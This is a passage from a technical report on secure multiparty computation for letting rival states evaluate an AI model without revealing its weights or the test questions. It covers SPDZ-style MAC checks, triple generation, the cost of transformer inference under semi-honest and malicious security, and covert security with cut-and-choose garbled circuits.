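Whatever the other coefficients are, exactly one value of r₁ makes δ equal 0, because δ₁ has an inverse modulo a prime. The errors therefore cancel with probability 1/p. If they do not cancel, the cheat has to add αδ to its number in the check, which means guessing α, and this also succeeds with probability 1/p. Altogether,

Pr[cheating succeeds] ≤ 1/p + 1/p = 2/p.

The chance that cheating goes undetected is about 2 percent for p = 101, which is far too high, and about one in nine billion billion for a 64-bit prime. More computing power doesn't help a cheating party, because the limit comes from numbers that party has never seen. Preparing the triples, by contrast, relies on encryption that a powerful enough computer could break.

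The original protocol, by Damgård and colleagues, has a weaker bound because it draws a single random number r and uses its powers r, r², r³ and so on as coefficients. The combined error is then a polynomial of degree T in r, which can be 0 at up to T values of r, so the chance that the errors cancel rises to as much as T/p. With 100 billion opened values and a 64-bit prime, that is about one in 180 million, which is still small, but the states could easily reduce it by using independent coefficients or a longer prime.

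The original version also revealed the key α during the final check, once the states had committed to their numbers, so the prepared material could be used for only one computation. According to Veldhuizen and colleagues, a later version, SPDZ-2, has a simpler check that lets the states keep the same key for several computations.

Once the check passes, the states open the score and check its MAC in the same way. One of them can still take the score and leave at this point. The check only ensures that neither can persuade the other to accept a false score.

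### Why ordinary computer arithmetic needs a different MAC

A 64-bit processor drops anything beyond the 64th binary digit, so it calculates modulo 2⁶⁴ without extra work. Working modulo a power of two also makes it easier to split numbers into bits, which is necessary for comparisons in an AI model, such as the ReLU. However, the SPDZ MAC is unsafe when used with arithmetic modulo a power of two.

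The proof above relies on every number except 0 having an inverse modulo a prime. Modulo 2ᵏ, even numbers have no inverse. For example, if k = 4, the states calculate modulo 16. If State A adds 8 to a secret value, it has to change the MAC by 8α modulo 16 to escape detection. This is 0 if α is even and 8 if α is odd, so State A only needs to guess whether α is even, and it succeeds half the time. A larger modulus does not help, because State A can always change just the top binary digit.

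The SPDZ2k protocol solves this by adding s extra binary digits. The real values still have k digits, but the states hold their shares and MACs modulo 2ᵏ⁺ˢ, and draw α at random from 0 to 2ˢ − 1. With k = 4 and s = 4, they calculate modulo 256. If State A again adds 8, it has to change the MAC by 8α modulo 256, which is different for each of the 16 possible keys, so its chance of passing the check falls from 1/2 to 1/16.

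*SoK* sets out the general argument. Suppose a cheat introduces an error δ that changes the real value, so δ is not a multiple of 2ᵏ. Let 2ᵛ be the largest power of two that divides δ. Then δ/2ᵛ is odd and therefore has an inverse, so to pass the check on a single value, the cheat would have to guess α modulo 2ᵏ⁺ˢ⁻ᵛ. Since v is smaller than k, this exponent is larger than s. At most one of the 2ˢ possible keys therefore fits, and the cheat succeeds with probability at most 2⁻ˢ, which is less than one in a trillion when s = 40.

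Working modulo a power of two requires longer shares. With 64-bit values and s = 40, each share has 104 bits and no longer fits into one machine word. A prime modulus gives a simple MAC and suits long chains of multiplications, while a power of two simplifies comparisons, so the choice depends on the computation.

### How two distrustful states make triples

SPDZ moves the heavy computation into an offline phase before the inputs are known. In the online phase, a multiplication takes two opened numbers and a little arithmetic. The offline phase has to produce the triple that the multiplication uses, without a trusted dealer. The mixed terms are again the difficulty. With a = a_A + a_B and b = b_A + b_B, the product c = ab includes a_A·b_B and a_B·b_A, which neither state can compute alone.

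The original SPDZ uses homomorphic encryption with a joint key, so either state can encrypt but both are needed to decrypt. Each state encrypts its shares of a and b. They add the encrypted shares to get encryptions of a and b, then multiply these to get an encryption of c. They decrypt c so that each gets only a share of it. They create the MACs similarly, multiplying by an encryption of α. Because a triple needs so little multiplication, they can use a scheme that supports only low-depth computation, which is much faster than fully homomorphic encryption. In Damgård and colleagues' version, one ciphertext carries about 12,000 numbers.

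A malicious state could submit a malformed ciphertext and learn something from the way the decryption goes wrong, so each state must attach a zero-knowledge proof that it knows what it has encrypted and has followed the format. The joint decryption has no such protection, and a cheating state can use it to add an error to c. The sacrifice and the MAC check catch that error later.

Someone must also generate the joint key. Damgård and colleagues assumed that the key already existed, which rivals cannot take for granted. SPDZ-2 added a protocol for generating it, but with only covert security.

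LowGear, one of two protocols in the 2018 paper *Overdrive*, needs no joint key because each state encrypts under its own. Suppose State A holds 6 and State B holds 9, and they want shares that add up to the product, 54. State A sends an encryption of 6. State B cannot read it, but can multiply it by 9, subtract a random number, say 20, and send the result back. State A decrypts the result to get 34, and State B keeps 20. The companion protocol, HighGear, keeps the joint key and suits larger groups. *Overdrive2k* (Orsini, Smart and Vercauteren, 2019) adapted the approach to arithmetic modulo a power of two, for which SPDZ2k had used oblivious transfer.

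MASCOT makes triples with oblivious transfer. It multiplies the two secrets one binary digit at a time, much as in the earlier example where State A offered the messages 10 and 52. This takes little computation, but the states must exchange messages for every digit. Homomorphic encryption sends less data but needs more computation. In *SoK*'s tests of maliciously secure protocols for a dishonest majority, MASCOT and SPDZ2k were the fastest at multiplying two lists of 1,024 numbers and adding up the products, but LowGear was faster at multiplying 128 by 128 matrices. That favours LowGear for AI models, whose computation is mostly matrix multiplication, although a slow connection between two capitals could change which protocol is fastest.

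### Why the preparation costs so much

Damgård and colleagues measured both phases with three parties on a local network. Preparing one 64-bit multiplication in the offline phase took about 13 milliseconds, and carrying it out in the online phase took 0.05 milliseconds. Later protocols are much faster, but the offline phase still takes longer because it needs encryption or oblivious transfer, proofs of good behaviour and spare triples for the sacrifice, while the online phase needs only simple arithmetic.

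Keller compared security models by multiplying two lists of 100,000 numbers and adding up the products, with all parties on one machine. A semi-honest two-party protocol took 0.9 seconds, and SPDZ with HighGear took 67 seconds, or about 0.7 milliseconds per multiplication. The gap of more than 70 times reflects both malicious security and a difference in technique, because the semi-honest protocol used oblivious transfer instead of homomorphic encryption. The 67 seconds don't include generating the joint key.

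Triples also take a lot of storage. For each one, a state keeps shares of three numbers and their three MACs, which take 48 bytes with a 64-bit prime. A model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 100 billion multiplications for each token, or piece of a word, that it produces. With a separate triple for each multiplication, each state would have to store 4.8 terabytes per token, or 480 petabytes if State B's test needed 100,000 tokens. The weights stay the same from one token to the next, so the states can mask each weight matrix once and prepare triples for whole matrices instead of single numbers. That greatly reduces the storage, but the states still have to multiply the large random matrices securely.

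Dividing the protocol into phases lets the rivals prepare triples for weeks before State B has chosen its questions, and if a failure occurs during that time, they lose only the work. But they then have to guard the stored triples as carefully as the weights. The opened differences d = x − a pass between the states, and anyone who later obtains both shares of a can add a to d and read x. An intruder in State B's computers who also copied State A's stored shares could recover the weights. Both states should therefore erase each triple as soon as they have used it. Erasure does not remove the ciphertexts they exchanged while making the triple, so the secrecy of a recorded run also depends on how long that encryption remains unbroken.

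## What does transformer inference cost under semi-honest and malicious security?

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of a text into a list of numbers, sends these lists through a stack of similar layers and then picks the next token. Running a trained model this way is called inference. An answer of 100 tokens takes 100 passes through the stack. Under secure computation, published times for a single pass through one small model range from under two seconds to more than half an hour. Better techniques explain some of this range, but much of it comes from how many parties take part, whom they trust, and whether the time includes the preparation before the run.

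### Where the time and data go

Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens, turns the scores into proportions with the softmax function, and mixes the tokens' lists in those proportions. The feed-forward part multiplies each list by a large weight matrix, applies a non-linear function such as GELU or SiLU, and multiplies by a second matrix. Between these parts, layer normalisation rescales each list to give its numbers a standard spread.

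Matrix products make up most of the arithmetic, and the time and communication they require depend heavily on the technique. *BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a matrix product in which one party held data on 128 tokens and the other held a 768 by 768 matrix of weights. The parties exchanged 18.4 gigabytes in 160 seconds with oblivious transfer, compared with 5 megabytes in half a second with BumbleBee's version of homomorphic encryption.

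The non-linear functions involve far less arithmetic, but they are hard to compute on secret shares. BumbleBee approximates one of them, GELU, in four pieces: roughly 0 when the input x is below −5, a cubic polynomial from −5 to −1.97, a polynomial of degree six from −1.97 to 3, and x itself above 3. An ordinary computer would calculate only the piece that applies, but the two states must not learn which one that is, because it would reveal the range containing the hidden number. They therefore calculate every piece, make three comparisons on shared values and use the hidden results to select the right answer. One run of GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, needs about 3.9 million GELUs.

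Softmax turns a row of scores x₁ to xₙ into proportions. If m is the largest score, the formula is

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ − m) / [ exp(x₁ − m) + … + exp(xₙ − m) ].

The states need comparisons to find m, then exponentials and a division. BumbleBee replaces exp(x) with (1 + x/64)⁶⁴, which takes six squarings. For x = −1 this gives 0.365 instead of 0.368. Layer normalisation needs the reciprocal of a square root, which is about as awkward to compute.

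Fractions add further communication. Protocols work on whole numbers, so they might store 1.50 as 150 and 2.00 as 200. The product is 30,000, and the parties have to drop two digits, a step called truncation, to get 300, which stands for 3.00. A party that holds only a share can't reliably do this alone, because it doesn't know what carries over from the other share. *LRD-MPC* (Tang, Wang and Annavaram, 2026) counts one more round of messages for each truncation, and a round takes about 35 milliseconds between Southern California and Seattle.

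Lu and colleagues timed each operation for GPT-2 and for LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that Meta released in 2023. The tests used semi-honest security between two parties on a fast local network. The input was 128 tokens for GPT-2 and 8 for LLaMA-7B, and each model generated one token.

| Operation | LLaMA-7B: time | LLaMA-7B: data | GPT-2: time | GPT-2: data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix products | 335 s | 2.0 GB | 103 s | 1.1 GB |
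| SiLU or GELU | 17 s | 2.1 GB | 21 s | 1.8 GB |
| Comparisons, exponentials and divisions, mostly for softmax | 11 s | 0.2 GB | 27 s | 1.7 GB |
| Layer normalisation and remaining multiplications | 18 s | 1.9 GB | 19 s | 1.7 GB |

For LLaMA-7B, matrix products accounted for 87 percent of the time spent on the itemised operations but only a third of the data sent. The other operations took about 50 seconds, so even eliminating the non-linear functions would save this system little time, although it would remove most of the traffic. In the semi-honest protocols that Tang and colleagues measured, matrix products took a smaller share, 36 to 51 percent of the running time.

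Data volume also does not reliably predict the number of rounds. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports both for the original 2017 transformer design under a maliciously secure three-party protocol. One run took 5,278 rounds, of which attention (including softmax) needed 3,222, layer normalisation 1,740, the feed-forward parts 300 and the MAC check 16. The feed-forward parts sent more than three times as much data as layer normalisation in about a sixth of the rounds. On a slower network with a delay of 4 milliseconds, layer normalisation took four times as long as on a local network, while the feed-forward parts took slightly more than twice as long.

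The number of rounds affects where two states should put their machines. Washington and Beijing are about 11,000 kilometres apart, and light in a glass fibre travels 200,000 kilometres per second, so a message between them takes at least 55 milliseconds. At that delay, 5,278 rounds take nearly five minutes, however fast the computers are. On a local network, the same run took 18 seconds in total, excluding preparation. The states would do much better to put their machines at one site and connect them with a short cable.

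### The semi-honest baseline

LLaMA-7B has become the usual benchmark for large models. *Puma*, by Dong, Lu and colleagues, generated one token with it in less than five minutes, using three semi-honest parties of which at most one may be corrupt. *BumbleBee* needs only two parties and no outside help. It took 7.96 minutes and exchanged 6.27 gigabytes to generate one token from an 8-token input. Each party used a cloud server with 64 virtual processors and 256 gigabytes of memory, connected at one gigabit per second with a delay of half a millisecond. *BumbleBee* has no separate offline phase, so these figures cover the whole run apart from loading the model.

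Lu and colleagues also ran PUMA on their own machines, which allows a fairer comparison with BumbleBee. They tested both on BERT-base, a 2018 Google model with about 110 million weights, using an input of 128 tokens. PUMA took 2.19 minutes and BumbleBee took 2.55, but BumbleBee sent 40 percent less data. For GPT-2 on a slower network, BumbleBee was faster. Giving up the honest majority therefore adds little time as long as both parties follow the protocol.

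Progress since then has been steady but not dramatic. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) moved two-party semi-honest inference to graphics processors, using fully homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and secret sharing for the rest. On average, it was 2.1 times faster than BumbleBee and sent 2.6 times less data during the online phase. Its largest model was BERT-large, with about 340 million weights, so it does not replace BumbleBee's result for LLaMA-7B. *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* (2026) uses the regular pattern of extreme values in language models to narrow the range of inputs that the non-linear functions must handle. This made softmax more than five times faster, and SiLU and a common form of layer normalisation about twice as fast.

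All these systems run a slightly altered copy of the model, because they round numbers and approximate functions. The effect is usually small. With BumbleBee, BERT-base's score was unchanged on one language test and fell from 0.616 to 0.608 on another. Cruder approximations of softmax and GELU are faster, but Cheng and colleagues report that they reduce accuracy by more than 5 percent unless the owner retrains the model. Tang and colleagues' method also changes the weights, replacing each large matrix with the product of two thinner ones to save up to a third of the running time. An inspector could probably accept a small error in a score. But if State A may retrain or compress its model for the test, State B has to consider whether doing so removed the dangerous abilities.

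### Function secret sharing and the dealer

The fastest two-party protocols use function secret sharing to avoid most of the interaction in non-linear functions. Suppose the states calculate modulo 100, where 50 to 99 stand for the negative numbers −50 to −1, and want to apply a ReLU to a hidden value x. A third party, the dealer, picks a random mask r, say 30. It writes a table with 100 entries in which entry c is ReLU(c − 30), splits each entry into two random shares, and gives each state one share of every entry.

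During the run, the states open only c = x + 30. If x is −3, they see 27, which reveals nothing about x because they don't know the mask. Each state looks up entry 27 in its own table. State A might find 61 and State B 39, which add up to 100, or 0 modulo 100, the correct value of ReLU(−3). Each state holds only a random-looking share of this result.

A table for 64-bit numbers would have 2⁶⁴ entries. Function secret sharing compresses it into a pair of short keys, each about a kilobyte for the simplest functions. A non-linear step then often takes a single round, but each key, like a triple, can be used only once. Xue and colleagues report 17.1 gigabytes of keys and other prepared material for one semi-honest run of BERT-base, and 256 gigabytes for LLaMA2-7B, a successor of LLaMA-7B. *FuseFSS* (2026) reduces the preparation by translating all the non-linear operations of BERT and GPT models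 into a few reusable steps.

For malicious security, the dealer also has to supply material that authenticates the results, so that a state can't alter its share unnoticed. *SHARK* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) introduced a protocol of this kind for two parties and a dealer. In October 2026, Xue and colleagues modelled such a protocol for BERT-base and estimated that it would need 37.6 gigabytes of offline material, 2.2 times the semi-honest amount. The run would take 43.9 seconds on a local network, including 37.6 seconds to distribute the material.

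*LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to authenticate a more compact type of key. It runs 1.49 to 2.69 times faster than Shark and sends 66.7 percent less data for BERT-base. If that saving applied fully to the 37.6 gigabytes, about 12.5 gigabytes would remain, which is less than the older semi-honest protocol needs.

Rivals would struggle to agree on a dealer. The dealer never sees the weights or questions and can leave before the run starts, which makes its job easier than that of a neutral computing party. But it knows every mask, and if it passed the masks to State B, State B could subtract them from the opened values and read State A's secrets, much as it could by using a corrupt State C's shares.

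Xue and colleagues would put the dealer into a protected module inside each party's graphics processor. The modules generate the keys locally, which reduces the data exchanged in advance for BERT-base to less than a megabyte. Using a performance model of the hardware, they estimate 3.8 seconds per run with malicious security and 1.4 seconds for the earlier semi-honest design. The modules have access to the inputs, so the two states would again have to trust a chip.

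The two states could also generate the keys themselves inside a secure computation. This takes one round of communication for each level of the tree from which a key is expanded, and a key can have dozens of levels. According to Xue and colleagues, this preparation takes far more resources than the run if the protocol has to be maliciously secure. They mention two recent attempts to reduce this overhead. KORD relies on paired chips that verify each other, while VeriFSS needs no special hardware and ties key generation and the keys' later use to a single checked run.

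### Malicious security with three parties

Mosformer replaces the dealer with a third computing party. The three parties generate the keys together and can check that the keys are well formed. During the run, they compute redundantly so that they can detect a false value from one party. The protocol is maliciously secure if at most one party is corrupt.

Running BERT-base with 128 tokens on a local network, Mosformer took 607 seconds and sent 72 gigabytes. That is about three times the time and eleven times the data that BumbleBee, a semi-honest system, needed on the same machines. Cheng and colleagues present Mosformer as competitive with semi-honest systems, but only its 59-second online phase is faster than BumbleBee's total of 185 seconds. Mosformer's other 548 seconds were spent on preparation.

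The online figure is the right one for a hospital that prepares material overnight and wants quick answers during the day. The total matters more for an arms control test. Inspectors can wait a few minutes for a score, but both states have to provide and guard the machines during both the preparation and the computation.

All the systems in the next table ran BERT-base with 128 tokens. Their hardware and networks differ, so the table can show orders of magnitude but not a ranking.

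| System | Security and trust | Time | Data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BumbleBee | Semi-honest, two parties | 153 s in all | 6.4 GB | Lu and colleagues |
| PUMA | Semi-honest, three parties, honest majority | 131 s in all | 10.8 GB | Lu and colleagues |
| Mosformer without checks | Semi-honest, three parties, honest majority | 20 s online, 323 s offline | 41.6 GB | Cheng and colleagues |
| Mosformer | Malicious, three parties, honest majority | 59 s online, 548 s offline | 72.0 GB | Cheng and colleagues |
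| Protocol modelled on Shark | Malicious, two parties and a dealer | 44 s including key delivery | 37.6 GB offline | Xue and colleagues |
| Protected module | Malicious, two parties and a trusted chip | 3.8 s in all | Under 1 MB offline | Xue and colleagues |

### How much does the security model itself cost?

Comparisons between systems mix the overhead of malicious security with differences in technique, programming and hardware, so a ratio measured in one setup may not hold in another. In Keller's inner product test on one machine, SPDZ took 74 times as long as the semi-honest two-party protocol. On a simulated slow network, with 100 megabits per second and a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds, the semi-honest protocol took 29 seconds and SPDZ took 170, a ratio of only 6. SPDZ sent less than twice as much data as the semi-honest protocol. The slow network increased SPDZ's running time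 by a smaller factor because SPDZ spent most of its time on encryption.

A cleaner method is to remove the checks from a maliciously secure protocol and run both versions on the same task. Cheng and colleagues did this for Mosformer. Keller did it for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, using MASCOT and SPDZ2k with three parties, two of which may be corrupt. He also tested a pair of closely related protocols for five parties with an honest majority.

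| Task and protocol | Trust assumption | Semi-honest | Malicious | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, Mosformer, both phases | Three parties, honest majority | 343 s | 607 s | 1.8 | Cheng and colleagues |
| BERT-base, function secret sharing (modelled) | Two parties and a dealer | 18.8 s | 43.9 s | 2.3 | Xue and colleagues |
| Logistic regression, Shamir sharing | Five parties, honest majority | 17 s | 44 s | 2.6 | Keller |
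| Logistic regression, MASCOT | Three parties, dishonest majority | 563 s | 2,559 s | 4.5 | Keller |
| Logistic regression, SPDZ2k | Three parties, dishonest majority | 63 s | 1,064 s | 17 | Keller |

With an honest majority or a dealer, malicious security takes roughly two to three times as long as semi-honest security. With a dishonest majority, it took between 4.5 and 17 times as long in these tests and required three to eight times as much data. The difference is plausible because an honest majority can check a cheat's work against its own, and a dealer can hand out correct material from the start, while two distrustful states have to produce and test all their material themselves. The ratio for SPDZ2k is high partly because its stripped-down version is so fast. Even with all its checks, SPDZ2k finished in less than half of MASCOT's time.

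*SoK*, which De Viti and colleagues published in December 2025, extends the comparison to 25 protocols in the same software, with one processor core per party. It covers comparisons, sorting, inner products and matrix products. The input sizes in its charts are not always the same. The inner products had 1,024 elements for malicious security with a dishonest majority, but 65,536 in the other three settings, so comparing the bars directly would greatly underestimate the overhead of malicious security with a dishonest majority.

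The same tests show that a protocol with stronger security isn't always slower. Yao's garbled circuits, with semi-honest security, were very fast at comparisons on a fast network but sent a 128-bit label for every bit of data. When De Viti and colleagues limited the bandwidth, a maliciously secure protocol with an honest majority was faster than the garbled circuits. Matching the protocol to the connection can matter more than choosing between semi-honest and malicious security, at least if the parties can count on an honest majority.

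For malicious security with a dishonest majority, the fastest protocol for comparisons and sorting works on single bits, and the fastest for matrix products works on large numbers. A transformer needs both kinds of operation in every layer, so the parties have to convert their shares back and forth. To do this, they prepare random numbers and share each one both as a whole number and bit by bit. These conversions are one reason a protocol that handles matrix products well may still be slow on a transformer.

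### What can two rivals run without a dealer?

Two rivals who accept neither a third party nor a trusted chip need malicious security between two parties, the setting with the least evidence. In October 2025, Cheng and colleagues called maliciously secure two-party inference for transformers an open challenge. General protocols such as SPDZ could do it in principle, but their overhead has limited researchers to smaller tasks.

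*SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has come closest to closing the gap. It is a maliciously secure framework for language models that speeds up the conversions between numbers and bits and evaluates non-linear functions with a new technique based on the Fourier transform. It runs up to 18.9 times faster than frameworks such as MP-SPDZ and MD-ML, and sends up to 103 times less data. The comparison with MD-ML, an earlier machine learning system for a dishonest majority, suggests that SMASH is meant for the same setting.

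Those are best-case ratios, and two states would not benefit from everything in the design. One of its main advances is that traffic grows linearly with the number of parties instead of quadratically, which hardly matters with only two. More efficient conversions would help them, and so would the fixed number of online rounds if their machines were far apart.

Of the systems that work between two parties without a dealer or a trusted chip, BumbleBee has the largest model with a published time per token, LLaMA-7B, and it is only semi-honest. Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their models. A rough estimate can start from BumbleBee's 7.96 minutes per token and assume a model with 100 billion weights, costs that grow in proportion to the weights, and a test of 5,000 prompts with answers of 200 tokens each, or one million tokens in total:

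7.96 minutes × 100/7 ≈ 114 minutes per token,

114 minutes × 1,000,000 tokens ≈ 216 years.

This is the semi-honest time on one pair of servers. Keller's ratios for a dishonest majority range from 4.5 to 17, so a reasonable guess is that malicious security would take 10 times as long, or about 19 hours per token and 2,160 years for the test.

The prompts don't depend on each other, so the states could give each prompt its own pair of servers. With 10,000 servers, the test would take 158 days. More servers would not help unless the states also split up the work on each answer, because each token depends on the ones before it. The traffic would be 90 petabytes with semi-honest security and perhaps 270 to 720 with malicious security. Over 5,000 connections and 158 days, that is at most about 11 megabytes per second per connection, which an ordinary network cable can carry. Computation is the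 bottleneck, and a great power could afford 10,000 servers for five months if the question were important enough.

The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. It could be too high because BumbleBee ran on ordinary processors, and Lu and colleagues cite studies in which graphics processors sped up one of its main encryption steps by up to a hundred times. Complete systems have so far gained much less. The estimate could be too low because the model may have far more than 100 billion weights, and real prompts are longer than 8 tokens. Many large models also save work by using only some of their weights for each token. They would lose much of that advantage under secure computation, because the choice of weights depends on the hidden question and the protocol has to conceal it. Grading also adds computation. The answers must stay secret, so a free-text answer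 may need a second model, running inside the same protocol, to judge whether it is dangerous.

Current frontier models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. At 19 hours per token, 10,000 tokens would take more than 20 years, and extra pairs of servers would not shorten that because the model generates tokens one at a time. State B could test the model with its reasoning switched off, but it would then probably underestimate what the model can do.

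Multiple-choice questions take much less time, because the model generates only one token per question and grading is a simple comparison. Suppose each of 5,000 questions is 100 tokens long and the time grows in proportion to the input length, which probably overestimates the time for the matrix products. Each question then takes about ten days, and 1,000 pairs of servers could finish the test in seven weeks. The test could measure the model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens, but not how well it could guide someone through months of laboratory work.

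## What does covert security promise, and how does a protocol catch a cheat?

In 2007, Aumann and Lindell sought a middle ground between semi-honest and malicious security, because maliciously secure protocols were then mostly too slow to use. They considered a party that cheats only if it expects to get away with it, which they believed was realistic in many "business, financial, political and diplomatic settings", because the embarrassment of exposure would do companies and institutions too much harm. They offer no evidence about diplomacy, and whether states behave this way is a question about deterrence rather than cryptography. The guarantee holds either way, because it covers every efficient attack, including one by a state that doesn't mind exposure, though against such a state it may provide little more than a warning.

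In covert security, cheating means achieving something that would be impossible in the ideal model, such as State B learning more about State A's weights than the score reveals. A state that uses a good pseudorandom generator where the protocol requires true random numbers has not cheated, because it gains nothing. A state that enters a different input has not cheated either, so covert security is no better than malicious security at catching a substituted model, however high the deterrence factor ε is.

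### Two definitions that fail

Aumann and Lindell explain why an obvious definition of covert security doesn't work. It would call a party covert if no efficient test can tell its messages from those of an honest party, and would require security only against such parties. Suppose the protocol requires State B to toss a fair coin, and State B makes 1 come up twice as often as 0. The difference would show over many runs, but a 1 in any single run doesn't prove cheating. Even if a test for some form of cheating exists, State A may not have it. If the states wrote the test into the protocol, State B would know about it and could design its attack to pass. The definition also excludes anyone willing to take a small risk of detection. If State B read all the weights in every run but gave itself away once in a million runs, it would not count as covert, so State A would have no guarantee against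 it.

The next idea is to build detection into the protocol. The protocol specifies when State A should announce that State B has cheated, and it must catch any cheating party with probability at least ε. This fails if State B cheats in only one run out of 100. State A can then catch State B in at most 1 percent of runs, so no protocol could meet the requirement with ε = 1/2.

Aumann and Lindell therefore tied detection to the amount of cheating. If State B's strategy succeeds in cheating with probability p, State A must catch it with probability at least ε · p. For the state that cheats in one run in a hundred, with ε = 1/2, this minimum probability is half a percent.

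### Never accusing an honest state

The protocol must also never lead one honest party to accuse another, except with negligible probability. Aumann and Lindell call this detection accuracy. Without it, a state caught cheating could blame a fault in the protocol.

This rules out accusations based on statistical suspicion. If State B's coin comes up 1 ten times in a row, State A may not accuse it of cheating, since a fair coin does that once in 1,024 tries. An accusation must rest on something an honest state would never do, such as sending a circuit that computes the wrong function. If more than two parties take part, the honest ones must also all name the same cheater, or they could not punish anyone.

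Detection accuracy covers only accusations made by a state that follows the protocol. A dishonest State A can still accuse an innocent State B, and Asharov and Orlandi point out in *Calling out Cheaters* that outsiders cannot tell a false accusation from a true one without further evidence.

### What can a cheating state take away?

Aumann and Lindell turned these ideas into three definitions, each stricter than the one before.

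The weakest, called the failed-simulation formulation, keeps the comparison between a real run and a simulated one but allows the simulation to fail sometimes. Let D be any efficient test that tries to tell the two apart, and let Δ measure how well it does:

Δ = | Pr[D accepts the ideal run] − Pr[D accepts the real run] |.

The protocol must then satisfy

Pr[State A catches State B] ≥ ε · Δ − μ,

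where μ is negligible. If Δ is close to 0, State B has achieved nothing that it could not also do in the ideal model. If Δ is large, State A has a good chance of catching it.

The problem with this definition is that it allows State B's cheating to depend on State A's weights. Suppose State B is the sender in an oblivious transfer and corrupts only the message that State A would receive if a certain weight bit were 0. The run continues normally if the bit is 1, but if it is 0, State A notices and announces that State B has cheated. State B could use the same idea to build an attack that risks detection only when the weights are worth stealing.

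The explicit-cheat formulation removes this option by changing the ideal model. State B may send the trusted outsider the instruction "cheat" instead of its questions, but it has to decide before it learns anything. If it cheats, the outsider immediately gives it all of State A's weights. The outsider then tells State A about the cheating with probability ε. Otherwise it says nothing and lets State B choose the score that State A receives. State B keeps the weights even if State A catches it.

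In the strong explicit-cheat formulation, the outsider first decides at random whether State B's cheating is detected. With probability ε, it tells State A about the cheating and gives State B nothing. Otherwise, State B receives the weights and control over the score. Aumann and Lindell compare the weaker version to a law that lets bank robbers keep the money after their arrest.

With ε = 9/10, the three definitions would allow State B the following:

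| Formulation | When State B decides to cheat | What State B may have learned if State A catches it | Possible chance of getting the weights by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed simulation | Possibly depending on the weights | All the weights | Up to 100% |
| Explicit cheat | Before it learns anything | All the weights | 100% |
| Strong explicit cheat | Before it learns anything | Nothing | 10% |

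The first two versions might be enough for companies that trade with each other every month and have more to lose from a broken relationship than from one leak. State A needs the strong version, because State B has to steal the weights only once. Under the first two, a high ε makes State A more likely to find out that it has probably lost its model, but doesn't make the loss any less likely.

### How covert security relates to the other models

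Malicious security implies covert security for every ε, under all three definitions. Its simulator always succeeds, so it never needs the instruction to cheat.

Covert security in turn implies semi-honest security, provided that ε is not negligible. This follows from detection accuracy. Rearranging the inequality above gives

Δ ≤ ( Pr[State A catches State B] + μ ) / ε.

A semi-honest State B does nothing that could lead to an accusation, so the right-hand side is negligible and State B learns nothing beyond the score. (Strictly, the proof allows the semi-honest party to choose a different input before the run.) If a state gives itself away only once in a million runs and ε = 1/2, the same inequality limits its Δ to at most about two in a million. If ε were 0, the definition would require nothing.

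The strong explicit-cheat formulation with ε = 1 is equivalent to malicious security with abort, as long as State A treats detected cheating like any other failed run. Every attempt to cheat then ends the run and gains nothing. The ordinary explicit-cheat formulation with ε = 1 is weaker than malicious security because State A always catches State B cheating, but State B still learns the weights.

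A test of an AI model may take thousands of separate runs. Aumann and Lindell proved that runs keep their guarantees when carried out one after another, and that under the failed-simulation definition the whole series has the lowest ε of any run in it.

### Send k circuits and open all but one

Their main protocol protects the evaluator against a garbler who builds faulty circuits. The method, called cut-and-choose, is to make several copies and inspect most of them. Let State B be the garbler here, so that a faulty circuit could leak State A's weights. Leaving out one refinement, the protocol works as follows:

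1. State A uses oblivious transfer to obtain the labels for its weights. A single transfer per bit serves all k circuits, because State B can join the k labels into one message.
2. State B sends k garbled circuits, along with commitments to the labels for its own questions.
3. State A picks one circuit at random to evaluate and tells State B which one.
4. State B opens the other k − 1 circuits by revealing all their input labels. State A decrypts them and checks that each computes the agreed function. It also checks that the labels match the commitments and the ones it received in step 1.
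5. If a check fails, or State B does not open the circuits, State A announces that State B has cheated. Otherwise State B reveals the labels for its questions in the last circuit, and State A evaluates it.

Opening the circuits reveals no secrets, because State B has not yet shown which labels stand for its questions. A single faulty circuit escapes only if State A happens to pick it for evaluation, which has a probability of 1/k. Therefore

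ε = 1 − 1/k.

Two copies give a deterrence factor of 1/2, and ten give 9/10. Making more than one faulty circuit doesn't help State B, because State A would then be certain to open at least one of them. If State A finds a faulty circuit, it stops before evaluating anything, so the fault cannot leak any weights.

State A learns the score first and has to pass it on. To stop it from lying, State B enters three extra random numbers, r, a and b. The circuit gives State A the score s and also computes

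α = r + s and β = a · α + b.

State A sends α and β to State B, which checks that they match and subtracts r to get the score. State A doesn't know a or b, so it has almost no chance of changing α and finding a matching β, though it can still refuse to send anything.

### Why the order of the steps matters

The security proof requires the oblivious transfers to come before the circuits. In the proof, the simulator for a cheating State A sends it a fake circuit that looks just like a real one but always outputs the right score. To get that score, the simulator must first send State A's weights to the outsider, and it can read those weights from State A's choices in the transfers. If the circuits came first, the simulator would have to build the fake one before it had the score.

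This order also makes it harder for State B to cheat. State B has to supply the labels for State A's weights before it knows which circuits State A will open. If it supplies a false label for one circuit, State A may open that circuit and see that the label doesn't match.

State B's own labels do not pass through oblivious transfer, so State B needs to commit to them before State A chooses which circuits to open. Otherwise State B could, at least in theory, build circuits that work with two sets of labels, one that makes a circuit compute the agreed function and another that makes it compute something else. It would show the first set for the circuits State A opens and use the second for the circuit State A evaluates.

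The refinement left out of the steps above deals with the spoiled message described earlier. State B could supply an invalid label for the case in which State A's first weight bit is 0, then learn the bit from whether State A complains. To prevent this, State A splits each bit into m random bits that add up to it modulo 2. With m = 3, for example, it might enter the bit 1 as 0, 1 and 0. The circuit adds them up again before doing anything else. Any m − 1 of these bits are random whatever the weight is, so State B would have to tamper with all m to learn anything, and State A would then notice with probability at least 1 − 2^(1−m). For the whole protocol, this gives

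ε = (1 − 1/k) · (1 − 2^(1−m)).

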